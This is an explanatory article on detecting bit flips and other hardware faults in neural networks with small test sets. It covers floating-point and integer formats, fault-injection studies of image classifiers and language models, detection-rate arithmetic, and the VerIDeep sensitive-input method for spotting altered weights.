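# Detecting Bit Flips and Other Hardware Faults in Neural Networks with Small Test Sets

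## Hardware faults and the idea of a small test set

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding a very large number of values. Some of these values, called weights, are set during training and stay the same from one run to the next, while others are computed anew for each input. A computer stores each value as a row of bits, which are zeros and ones. Hardware errors sometimes change a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which is called a bit flip. Often the program keeps running without an error message, and the network gives an answer that may be right or wrong.

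One way to notice such a fault is to keep a few test inputs, run them through the system now and then, and compare the outputs with those from when the system was working correctly. An ordinary run uses the weights, the memory and the arithmetic circuits together, so a handful of inputs exercises all three with little computation. But the fault may not change the outputs for those few inputs. How often that happens depends largely on where the fault is and how it changes a number.

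### Where the numbers sit, and how they go wrong

Most large networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), with their weights held in DRAM, the large memory beside the GPU. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes how data moves from DRAM through a cache (a small, fast memory for copies of data in use) shared by the whole chip, then through a smaller cache for each group of cores. The data finally reaches registers, the slots where an arithmetic unit reads its inputs and writes its results. Activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next, move through the same memories.

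Some small networks run entirely on the chip. *FKeras* (Weng, Meza and colleagues, 2024) discusses one for a particle detector at CERN, which has about 2,000 six-bit weights and finishes a run in 25 nanoseconds. Its activations last no more than one clock cycle, so only the weights are stored long enough for radiation to matter.

How far an error spreads depends on where the fault occurs. A corrupted weight in memory is used in every run until something overwrites it. When the fault is in the processor, the pattern of errors depends on the circuit. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated defects in the circuits of an NVIDIA H100 GPU. A defect in a tensor core, the unit that multiplies small blocks of numbers at once, corrupted the same bit in three-by-three patches of results. A defect in an ordinary multiply-and-add unit left most results correct but occasionally produced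 a very large error. A defect in a cache corrupted an entire row of a matrix. *When zero becomes one* (Pickard, 2024) describes an earlier University of Rochester study that flipped bits six to seven billion times in a small AI chip designed by Arm. The block that distributes weights most needed protection, because the chip uses each weight in many multiplications.

Radiation is the best-known cause of hardware faults. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) explain in *ITHICA* that neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from a chip's own packaging release electric charge in the silicon, and that enough charge in the wrong spot flips a bit without damaging the chip. Other faults come from flaws in the chip that factory testing misses, or from circuits wearing out with use.

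Operators can cause faults themselves by lowering the voltage to save power. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) explains that signals pass through logic gates more slowly as the voltage falls, and that a circuit can store a wrong value when a signal arrives after the clock has ticked. According to *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), low voltage raises error rates in both on-chip memory and arithmetic units.

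People can also cause faults on purpose. Lin and colleagues flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU using Rowhammer, an attack that rapidly reads neighbouring rows of memory. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of image classifiers.

Engineers classify faults by how long they last. A transient fault occurs once and does not damage the hardware. A permanent fault persists, such as a point in a circuit that stays at 0 regardless of the signal it receives. An intermittent fault comes and goes, often as temperature, voltage or workload changes. Tyagi and colleagues treat it as a permanent defect that appears only under some conditions.

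A short fault can still leave a lasting error. If a particle flips one bit of a stored weight, the weight stays wrong until the system reloads it, and a test input can expose the error at any time before then. If the particle strikes a multiplier instead, it corrupts one result, and a later test will find nothing. Small test sets are therefore suited to detecting corrupted weights and permanent defects, and they catch intermittent faults only if the fault is active when the test runs.

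Silent data corruption is a wrong result from hardware that raises no error signal. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, distinguish it from two other outcomes. A fault may be masked, leaving the output unchanged, or it may crash the program, in which case no test input is needed to detect it. Error-correcting codes, extra bits with which a memory repairs small errors, remove many faults before they reach a program, but they have limits. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, describe how a single driver circuit in the HBM3 memory of recent GPUs can corrupt 32 bits in one access, twice what the memory's built-in code can repair.

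### What one flip does to a number

In 2003 a candidate in a Belgian election received 4,096 votes that nobody could account for. That number is 2 to the power 12, and Pickard repeats the explanation that one bit in the machine's count had flipped from 0 to 1. Each bit in a plain whole number has a fixed value, so a flip adds or subtracts exactly that amount.

Networks mostly use other formats. The 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, works like scientific notation in base two. One bit *s* gives the sign, eight bits give an exponent *e*, and 23 bits give a fraction *m*. For ordinary values the number is

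(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

where 1.m is a binary number between 1 and 2. The value 0.5 has sign 0, exponent 126 (01111110 in binary) and a fraction of all zeros. Flipping one bit of it can give any of these:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 (FP32) | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
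| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10^−8 |

The spread comes from the exponent. Ko and colleagues work through the arithmetic for BF16, a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits but only seven fraction bits. If we count exponent bits from 0 at the lowest, a flip of bit *p* multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^p). This factor is 2 for the lowest bit and 2^128 for the top bit. A sign flip changes the number by twice its size, and a flip in the fraction changes it by at most half its size.

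The direction of a bit flip matters as much as its position. Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the number, while changing it from 1 to 0 shrinks the number towards zero, which can do no more harm than deleting the weight. Most weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude, and all such numbers have a 0 in their top exponent bit, so that is the dangerous bit in most weights. Flipping it turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into "not a number", a special code that makes the result of nearly any calculation using it "not a number" too.

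Integer formats have no exponent. In signed 8-bit form, the top bit is worth −128 and the other seven are worth 64 down to 1, so the number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the top bit changes 5 to −123, while flipping the lowest bit changes it to 4. Multiplying each integer by a scale factor gives the real weight. With a scale of 0.01, the stored 5 represents 0.05, and the worst flip changes that to −1.23, which is a large but bounded error.

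Breier and colleagues fired pulses at real hardware and corrupted a broadly similar share of bits in every number format. The floating-point classifiers lost almost all their accuracy after a single pulse, while the 8-bit version of one large network still classified about 70% of images correctly.

The largest floating-point errors do the most damage and are also the easiest to catch. A change in the seventh decimal place of one weight will probably do no harm, and only a very exact comparison would detect it. Faults between these extremes are the difficult ones, because they can make some answers wrong without changing the outputs on a handful of test inputs.

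### Running the test

The tester first chooses inputs x₁ to xₙ, runs them on a system believed to be healthy, and stores the results r₁ to rₙ as reference outputs. Later the tester runs the same inputs on the system being tested and measures the distance between each new output and its reference. If any distance exceeds a set tolerance, the test raises an alarm. With a tolerance of zero, the outputs must match bit for bit.

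The reference is the healthy network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If a healthy network takes a certain dog for a horse, "horse" is the reference, and the test should flag a faulty system that correctly answers "dog". The reference must be recorded on sound hardware, because a reference recorded on a defective machine makes the defect look normal. Any deliberate change to the weights requires new references. The test also has to be repeated. Meta reports that a device may fail its checks only after months of use, and that such failures depend on voltage, frequency and temperature as well as on the data.

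Comparison with a stored reference works only if a healthy system gives the same output every time, a condition that Vavelidou and colleagues stress for processor tests in general. Floating-point arithmetic makes this harder because each addition rounds its result, so the order of additions can change the total. In FP32, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU program that adds in a different order on different runs can therefore produce slightly different outputs without any fault. The tester can force a fixed order and require an exact match, or allow a tolerance and miss faults that change the output by less than that.

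Checking a stored weight file against a previously recorded hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, shows whether the file has changed. The check does not test the caches, registers and multipliers that later use the weights, so a defective multiplier can still produce wrong outputs from an unchanged file.

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) illustrate what test inputs can add. They put a small computer board in a proton beam while it classified images with ResNet-20, a modest image network. The inputs were ten pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection, and the network had labelled them all correctly before the beam came on. The board drew from these pictures at random, in blocks of 100 runs. In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining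 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures shows a bird.

The program was still running, and answers still arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The operating system had logged no related error, and the power readings were in their usual range. A memory test had passed just before the block, though it covered only 0.5% of the memory. Only the comparison of answers with known labels revealed the problem, and any one of the ten pictures would have been enough. The episode lasted until a scheduled reload at the end of the block, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted otherwise.

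This fault was crude, and the pictures were ten consecutive images from the standard test set, which nobody had picked for their sensitivity. It is also only one episode, although a second block contained three wrong answers and there may have been others, since the team kept its record of answers for only 62 of 92 blocks. The case shows that a system can pass every routine health check and still be plainly wrong, but we can learn little from it about subtler faults.

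### Measuring how good a test is

Real faults are too rare to evaluate a test with, so researchers introduce faults deliberately, usually in software, and observe the effects. This is called fault injection. Chai and colleagues distinguish three levels of it. Changing weights or activations inside the network's own program is fast but ignores how the chip works. Changing values as a GPU executes its instructions is closer to the hardware. Simulating the chip's internal structure is more accurate still, but so slow that it is hardly practical for large models.

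A fault model specifies which faults to inject, how many and where, and fault models differ greatly between studies. *AFarePart* (2025) assumes transient flips and concentrates on the least significant bits of integer weights. Ko and colleagues spread flips evenly over all 16 bits of BF16 numbers, so half land in the exponent. Tyagi and colleagues assume a single permanent defect and take its bit patterns from circuit simulation.

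Fault coverage, or detection rate, is the share of injected faults that a test detects:

coverage = faults detected ÷ faults injected

A coverage figure means little without its fault model. A test could catch nearly every flip in a top exponent bit but almost none in the lowest bit of an integer weight. Coverage also depends on which faults are counted. Suppose 1,000 faults are injected, 500 of which could never change an answer in use, and the test catches 450 of the other 500. Coverage is 45% over all faults and 90% over the harmful ones. The number of faults sampled also limits the precision of the estimate. A test that catches all of 500 randomly drawn faults could still miss up to about 0.6% of the faults in the fault model, at 95% confidence.

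A false alarm is a report of a fault in a healthy system. Even a low rate adds up when the test runs often. At one false alarm per 1,000 tests, a machine that tests itself every minute will raise one or two a day, and its operators will soon stop believing the alarms. A coverage figure is incomplete without a false-alarm rate, because a test that always raises the alarm has perfect coverage.

### Label, logits or internal tensor

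Coverage also depends on what the tester compares. A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and its label is the class with the highest score. Suppose the healthy logits for cat, dog and horse are 2.1, 5.3 and 0.4, and a fault lowers the dog logit to 4.9. The label is still "dog", so the tester can detect the fault only by comparing logits, which differ by 0.4. Memon and colleagues kept only the label, and note that their check could not detect such a change. Some of the "correct" answers under the beam may therefore have come from altered scores.

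Labels still have practical advantages. They take almost no space and are often the only output available to a finished product's user. Harmless rounding differences change a label only when two classes are nearly tied. Logits take more space, especially in language models. There, the counterpart of the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The Llama 3.2 models that Chai and colleagues tested have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the logits for each generated token take about half a megabyte in FP32.

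A tester with access to the network's internals can instead compare an internal tensor, an array of intermediate values from some layer. This can reveal an error that later layers would have hidden, and the first layer that differs from its reference gives a clue to where the fault lies. However, a tensor from an early layer cannot reveal a fault that enters the calculation later, so the tester still has to compare the final outputs.

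## How a flipped bit changes, or fails to change, a network's output

A test input reveals a corrupted weight only if the error reaches the network's output. The weight multiplies an input, the product is added to many others, and the sum goes through further layers before the network outputs a label. The error can vanish, shrink or grow at any of these steps, depending on both the input and the fault.

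### One weight, four inputs

Take a unit with two inputs that computes

h = max(0, w1·x1 − x2)

where w1 = 0.5. The network answers A if h exceeds 0.75 and B otherwise. A flip in the lowest exponent bit of w1 changes it from 0.5 to 1.

| Input (x1, x2) | Healthy h | Faulty h | Healthy label | Faulty label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | B | B |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | B | B |
| (4, 0) | 2 | 4 | A | A |
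| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | B | A |

The input (0, 1) hides the fault because it multiplies the bad weight by zero. With (1, 2), the fault changes the sum from −1.5 to −1, but the max function replaces both negative values with 0. With (4, 0), the fault doubles h, but both values are above the 0.75 threshold, so a tester would notice the fault by comparing h but not by comparing labels. The fault changes the label only for (1, 0), where h rises from 0.5 to 1 and crosses the threshold.

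For nonnegative inputs, the fault changes the label exactly when 0.75 + x2 < x1 ≤ 1.5 + 2·x2.

### Through the layers of a real network

If a flip changes a weight by δ, the product of the weight and its input changes by δ times the input. The flip therefore has no effect when the input is zero, and its effect grows with the size of the input. Zeros are common because many networks apply the function max(0, z), known as ReLU, after each layer. A unit may add up thousands of products, so an ordinary-sized change in one of them barely moves the total, but a change of 10^38 far outweighs the others. ReLU turns a huge negative sum into 0 but passes a huge positive one on unchanged.

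In a language model, each layer outputs a table with one row per token and one column per unit. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, flipped the top exponent bit of a single weight and traced the resulting error. Every token uses that weight, so the error corrupted a whole column, and the next layer, which mixes the columns, spread it to the entire table. When they instead flipped a bit in one computed activation, the error affected only one token's row, and the next normalisation layer masked it.

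A normalisation layer rescales each token's values to a standard overall size. One common kind divides them by their root mean square. Suppose four values are all 1 and a fault turns the last into 1,000. The root mean square becomes about 500, so the layer outputs 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 and 2. This shrinks the faulty value from 1,000 to 2, but it also nearly erases the three correct values. If this happens to one token in a long prompt, the model may still answer correctly using the other tokens. A corrupted weight affects every token, which is probably why Sun and colleagues found faults in weights more damaging than faults in single activations.

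It is less clear whether early or late layers are more fragile, so a tester cannot assume that either end of the network is safe. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in the activations of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini as it answered science questions. Accuracy stayed between 81.3% and 82.2% for faults in the first 29 of its 32 blocks and fell to just over 80% for faults in the last three, where few layers remain to dampen an error. Chai and colleagues flipped bits in GPU registers and found that the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B was by far its most fragile. Their other models had weak spots at various depths.

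The kind of layer is a somewhat better guide to whether a flip changes the output. Chai and colleagues counted how often an error in a component's output changed the model's answer. The share was generally below 2% for normalisation layers. It was highest in every model for the output layer, which computes the logits, and exceeded 18% there in the smallest Qwen3. Huang and colleagues found that, within the last block, flips did the most damage in the layer that reduces a wide set of activations back to a narrow one. A flip there cut Phi's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%. The researchers attribute the damage to the change in width, which concentrates errors instead of spreading them out. The layer's position may matter too, since it comes last in its block, so nothing after it there can dampen its errors.

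Much of the remaining error has no effect on the final choice, because the answer is still correct if the right class or multiple-choice option scores highest. A language model writing a longer answer makes such a choice for every token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a plus sign in the working of a maths problem became a minus, and the final answer was wrong. Faults lowered performance by an average of 1.65% in their multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% in tasks with written answers. Some tokens matter far more than others. When Huang and colleagues injected faults at every fourth token of one maths answer, accuracy held steady at most positions but fell by up to 10% at two of them.

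### The 2019 study of 19 image classifiers

Researchers long regarded neural networks as tolerant of small damage, because deleting many weights or adding noise to them reduced accuracy only slightly. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) examined the worst effect a single bit flip could have. They tested 19 image classifiers with FP32 weights across MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

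One study flipped every bit of every weight in eight digit classifiers, the largest of which had 85,670 weights, and measured accuracy on all 10,000 validation images after each flip. The same procedure would have taken about 942 days for VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, so for the ImageNet networks the study sampled 20,000 weights, flipped only the top exponent bit, and used a tenth of the validation images.

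They measured damage as the relative accuracy drop:

RAD = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 0.25. A weight counted as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits caused a relative drop of more than 0.1. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Doubling a network's width left this share almost unchanged.

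In the remaining network, 99% of the weights were vulnerable. This network was a copy of one of the digit classifiers, with ReLU replaced by a function that lets negative values through. When a flip makes a negative weight enormous, the result is usually an enormous negative sum, which ReLU sets to 0. The replacement function doesn't do this, so flips in negative weights were as dangerous as flips in positive ones.

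Nearly all the damage came from flips in the top exponent bit. In the five networks for which Hong and colleagues report the direction of the flip, every damaging flip turned a 0 into a 1. The CIFAR-10 version of AlexNet had 1,185,964 damaging flips spread over 1,185,957 vulnerable weights, so almost every vulnerable weight had exactly one damaging bit out of 32. These results are compatible with the older view because an attacker who can choose the bit can target about half the weights, but a random flip seldom hits a damaging bit. For VGG16, Hong and colleagues put the chance at 1.3% or a little more.

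In 2023, Santriaji, Algary and colleagues, in *Integrity Protection for Encrypted DNN Inference*, repeated the bit-by-bit comparison on a digit classifier with 34,720 weights. The worst flip of the top exponent bit cut accuracy from 98% to 16.5%, while no flip in the fraction lowered it by more than 5%. To their surprise, flips in the next four exponent bits were also harmless, and flips in two lower exponent bits did more damage. They attribute this to the activation function, but the bits' values are a simpler explanation. In any weight between 1/128 and 2 in size, those four bits are all 1, so flipping one can only shrink the weight. The exponent bits below them are often 0, and flipping a 0 to a 1 enlarges the weight.

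Shrinking one weight does little, but losing many at once can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) set increasing shares of a small digit classifier's weights to zero. With 40% zeroed, accuracy averaged 70% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Some networks stayed nearly intact while others were ruined, depending at least partly on which weights were zeroed.

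Two changes made the 2019 networks much less vulnerable to bit flips. Capping every activation at 6 reduced the vulnerable share in AlexNet from 47% to 3%. Storing weights in low-precision formats reduced it from 50% to 1–2% in a digit classifier. Batch normalisation, a common layer type in image networks, made little difference. After training, it divides by stored constants instead of by the size of the current values, so an abnormally large value stays proportionally large.

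### Random flips in language models

Sun and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults into language models, most of which had seven or eight billion weights. They measured performance as a model's score with a fault divided by its score without one, and it fell by 2.28% on average. The largest fall, 13.09%, occurred when Qwen2.5-7B solved school maths problems with two bits flipped in the same weight. They used double flips for memory faults because error-correcting codes repair single ones.

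The 13% fall is about what one would expect if flipping the top exponent bit nearly always ruined the answer and other flips seldom mattered, because two random flips in a 16-bit weight include that bit 12.5% of the time. The answers are consistent with this explanation, since 13.28% of them contained repeated or meaningless tokens under memory faults, and flips in the fraction bits alone never produced such text. Other models and tasks suffered less, so the explanation applies at best to the worst case.

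Huang and colleagues tested single bit flips in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. On average across the models, the worst type of fault lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5% on yes-or-no questions and from 42.4% to 37.4% on programming tasks. The loss depended on which bit was flipped. When the team flipped only the top exponent bit of an activation, Phi's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell by 21.2 points, from 84.0% to 62.8%, while flips at every other position left it above 80%. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so that bit alone would lower accuracy by 1.3 points on average, which matches the measured loss from random flips at the same stage.

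The number format matters for the same reason. Huang and colleagues rank integer weights as the most robust, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. FP16 has five exponent bits, so a flip in its top exponent bit multiplies a number by 65,536, compared with 2^128 in BF16. FP32 has the same exponent range as BF16 but twice as many bits, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit. Sun and colleagues likewise found that 4-bit and 8-bit integer versions of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all their accuracy under faults that made the BF16 version less accurate.

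*BitFlipScope* (2025) claims the opposite, that 8-bit weights amplify a flip because each weight has fewer bits. This may be true of a typical flip, since half the bits of an 8-bit integer change it by at least 16 steps out of 256, whereas many flips in a floating-point fraction change the weight very little. But the worst flip does far less to an integer weight than to a floating-point one, and measured accuracy depends mostly on the worst flips. Integer weights therefore have fewer catastrophic faults, but also fewer faults that are obvious to a tester.

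Bit flips can make a model collapse even when its weights are integers. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials with an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model, in which each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100 in 26 trials but stayed near normal in most. Each trial involved many flips, but in some of the collapses, one of those flips alone was enough to reproduce the failure. A flip can change an integer weight only by a bounded amount, but this can still cause a large error if the weight multiplies a very large activation.

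At first, harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of flips. Phi averaged 65.5% over Huang and colleagues' 13 tasks without faults, 64.0% after one flip in a weight and 61.9% after two. The loss slightly more than doubled, as one would expect if the second flip mainly added another chance of hitting the top exponent bit. In tests by Chai and colleagues, the share of runs that crashed or gave a wrong output rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing either result, eight faults would do so in 86% of runs, so the faults hardly seem to interact. Most of the increase came from crashes rather than silent errors.

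Larger models are not reliably more resistant to bit flips. Sun and colleagues found no trend with size among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, the larger of two models in each family failed less often overall, but their largest model had only 3.2 billion weights and their failure count includes crashes. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) also report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that smaller models degrade more, but they studied deliberately chosen flips and give few details about their experiments.

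Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. A test prompt therefore cannot reveal a bad weight in an expert that it never uses. Huang and colleagues found that only 20% to 30% of the experts were active in two of their tasks, and that flips in weights did less harm than in an ordinary model of the same series. Sun and colleagues made the same comparison with a different model and found slightly more harm on multiple-choice questions and less on written answers. Faults in the router are rarer because it is tiny, but when Sun and colleagues injected faults there, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials.

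### Flips chosen to do harm

The average effect of random flips is a poor guide to the damage an attacker could do by choosing which bit to flip. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one chosen bit reduced several language models to near-zero accuracy, in both BF16 and 8-bit integer formats, and that larger models did not reliably have fewer critical bits. In Qwen3-4B, 15 different single-bit flips in the BF16 version and 3 in the 8-bit version each pushed accuracy on a general-knowledge test below a set threshold.

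If those counts are meant to be complete, they are hard to reconcile with the random-flip experiments. A BF16 model with four billion weights has about 64 billion weight bits, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a sizeable share of the top exponent bits are dangerous to flip. The 15 are more likely the flips that one search found. They show that a single flip can be enough, but the difference between 15 and 3 is weak evidence about the two formats.

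Yan and colleagues compared chosen flips with random ones and found a mean accuracy of 0.052 after one group of chosen flips and 0.573 after random flips. They do not clearly state how many bits each trial flipped, so the finding that chosen flips lowered accuracy more is more trustworthy than the size of the difference.

Flips that destroy a model are easy to detect, but an attacker can also choose subtler ones. Hong and colleagues found single flips that made an image classifier assign one chosen picture to a chosen wrong class while its overall accuracy fell by less than 5%. A test on ordinary pictures would probably miss such a fault, because the classifier still labels nearly all of them correctly.

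### How many ordinary inputs it takes

Suppose a fault changes the label on a fraction p of all inputs. One randomly chosen input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

To detect the fault with 95% probability, the tester needs this to be at most 0.05, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3/p. Detecting a fault that changes one label in a thousand (p = 0.001) takes 2,995 inputs, while detecting one that changes three in ten (p = 0.3) takes 9.

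The example unit shows how widely p can vary between the bits of a single weight. If x1 and x2 each take any value from 0 to 4 with equal probability, the share of inputs whose label changes is the area where the healthy and faulty units disagree, divided by 16.

| Bit flipped in w1 | New w1 | Inputs with a changed label | Inputs needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | 90% | 2 |
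| Lowest exponent bit | 1 | 23% | 12 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 | 11% | 25 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 | 10% | 30 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10^−8 | 1 in 39 million | about 117 million |

The smallest flip, in the last row, is much easier to detect if the tester compares the exact value of h instead of the label. It changes h whenever the healthy h is above zero, which happens for a quarter of the inputs, so 11 inputs are enough. In a deep network, later rounding can erase such a small difference before it reaches the output.

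The same formula applies to the 2019 results of Hong and colleagues, who counted a flip as severe if it caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 0.1. Their CIFAR-10 AlexNet labelled 84% of images correctly, so a severe flip changed at least 8.4% of all labels, and 35 random images would detect it with 95% probability. A small set of ordinary images will therefore usually detect severe flips, and a tester needs special inputs mainly for faults below the threshold.

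A tester needs to know how p varies from fault to fault, because published averages can mislead. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues collected estimates of how often a random transient fault changes an image classifier's answer, which range from 0.1% to 1.6%. Each figure averages over many different faults, most of which have no effect on any input. Suppose 1% of faults change 30% of labels and the other 99% change none. The average is 0.3%, and putting that into the formula gives 998 inputs. Yet nine inputs would catch 95% of the faults that change any labels, and no number of inputs would reveal the other faults through their labels.

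The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. Ten nearly identical photographs activate mostly the same units and tend to miss the same faults, so together they may detect few more faults than one of them would alone.

Testers can construct inputs to raise p for the faults that ordinary data miss. In the worked unit, the input (1.5, 0) gives h = 0.75 exactly, so the label without a fault is B. Any increase in w1, even from a flip in its lowest fraction bit, pushes h over the threshold and changes the label to A. Finding that lowest-bit flip with random inputs would take about 117 million of them. The constructed input misses every decrease in w1, so the tester needs a second input just on the other side of the threshold to detect those. Inputs this close to a threshold are also prone to false alarms from rounding.

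## Inputs chosen by gradient to react to any weight change

The input (1.5, 0) was easy to construct because the example unit has one weight and a known threshold. A real network has millions of weights, and the tester doesn't know which one will change. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposed searching for inputs, called sensitive samples, that react to almost any small change in the weights.

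Zecheng He and colleagues were worried about cloud companies rather than faulty chips. After a customer uploads a trained network, an intruder or the company itself may alter it or replace it with one that is cheaper to run. The customer cannot rely on a hash, because a dishonest host can report the hash of the original file while running a different one. The customer instead sends a few inputs and compares the host's answers with those from a trusted copy. They assumed that the host carries out the calculation correctly, so their method is designed to detect changed weights, not faults in the arithmetic.

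### The objective

Let f(W, x) be the network's outputs for weights W and input x, and suppose the weights change by δ. If the change is small, each output i becomes approximately

f_i(W + δ, x) ≈ f_i(W, x) + Σ_j (∂f_i/∂w_j) · δ_j

The derivative ∂f_i/∂w_j is the rate at which output i moves as weight j moves. The customer doesn't know δ, so the best plan is to make the derivatives large overall. He and colleagues define the sensitivity of an input as the sum of their squares:

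S(x) = Σ_i Σ_j (∂f_i/∂w_j)²

They then look for the input with the highest S within a distance ε of some natural input and within the permitted range, such as 0 to 255 for pixels. If the weight changes are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the expected squared change in the outputs is σ²S to first order. So an input with a high S reacts strongly to random damage on average, although a particular weight change δ may still leave its outputs unchanged.

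The search starts from a natural image. At each step, the program computes how slightly brightening each pixel would change S, adjusts all the pixels a little to raise S, and clips any value outside the range 0 to 255. It stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image has drifted further than ε from the original. Each step needs second derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary training step. Even so, making one input took an average of only 3.2 seconds on a desktop-class GPU in the conference version of He, Zhang and Lee's *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*.

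Unusually sensitive inputs can be recognisable, which matters only if the host might be dishonest. A tester concerned only with hardware faults can therefore drop the limit ε and let the search continue. When He and colleagues did this for a face image, the sensitivity rose well above its starting value before levelling off, but visible artefacts appeared in the picture.

An input with a high S can still keep its label when a weight changes. In the example unit, the derivative of h with respect to w1 is x1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The most sensitive inputs therefore have x1 = 4, the largest value allowed. One of them is (4, 0), where doubling the weight left the label unchanged.

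The networks in *VerIDeep* end in a softmax, a function that turns logits into probabilities adding up to 1, and this changes which inputs the search prefers. He and colleagues also computed S for the weights of the last layer only, because every attack they knew of modifies that layer and the outputs react to it most. With two classes, the derivative of a class's probability p with respect to a weight leading to that class is

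a · p · (1 − p)

where a is the activation that the weight multiplies. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classes are tied and about 0.01 when the network is 99% sure. Raising S thus pushes the image towards strong activations and also towards a near tie, where a small weight change can tip the label. Near ties also invite false alarms from rounding. He and colleagues guarantee a false-alarm rate of zero, but only by assuming that a healthy network's outputs never vary.

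### Covering the neurons

One sensitive input is often not enough, because some of the network's neurons (units such as the one in the example) output zero for it. Take a weight w leading out of a neuron with output a into a sum u. The chain rule gives

∂f/∂w = (∂f/∂u) · a

If a is 0, the derivative is 0, however sensitive the input is to other weights. Because S is a total, a high value can hide such gaps. Suppose four weights contribute 100, 0, 0 and 0 to S for one image and 20 each for another. The search ranks the first image higher, 100 to 80, although the outputs for that image do not react to small changes in three of the four weights.

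He and colleagues deal with this by generating many sensitive inputs and keeping a small set that together activate as many neurons as possible. Finding the best set is too slow in general, so they choose greedily. The program first picks the input that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the input that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

Ten inputs chosen this way for a face-recognition network activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. The other 800 neurons output zero on all ten inputs, so the inputs cannot reveal even a large change in a weight leading out of those neurons. The only exception is a bit flip that turns the weight into infinity or "not a number", because multiplying either by zero gives "not a number".

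Covering every neuron, meaning that each is active for at least one test input, is enough for the last layer, where each weight feeds directly into a class score. In earlier layers, a weight affects the output only if the neurons at both ends are active. Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs*, give the example of two connected neurons that are each active for a different test input. Both neurons are covered, but no test reveals a small change in the weight between them.

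### Detection rates for tampered networks

*VerIDeep* describes tests on four image classifiers. One was a 16-layer face recogniser with a trojan, an alteration that makes a network misclassify any picture containing a chosen trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses, but classify other pictures normally. The researchers retrained a seven-layer traffic-sign classifier on bad data so that it misread stop signs, in one version as any other sign and in another always as a 100 km/h speed limit. They compressed the weights of a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier from 32 bits to 8, which lowered its accuracy by 3.6%, and added random noise to some of the weights of a single-layer network.

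A test succeeded if the label changed on at least one input. These are the detection rates for sensitive inputs chosen by neuron cover, with only the label visible:

| Change to the network | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in the face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
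| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

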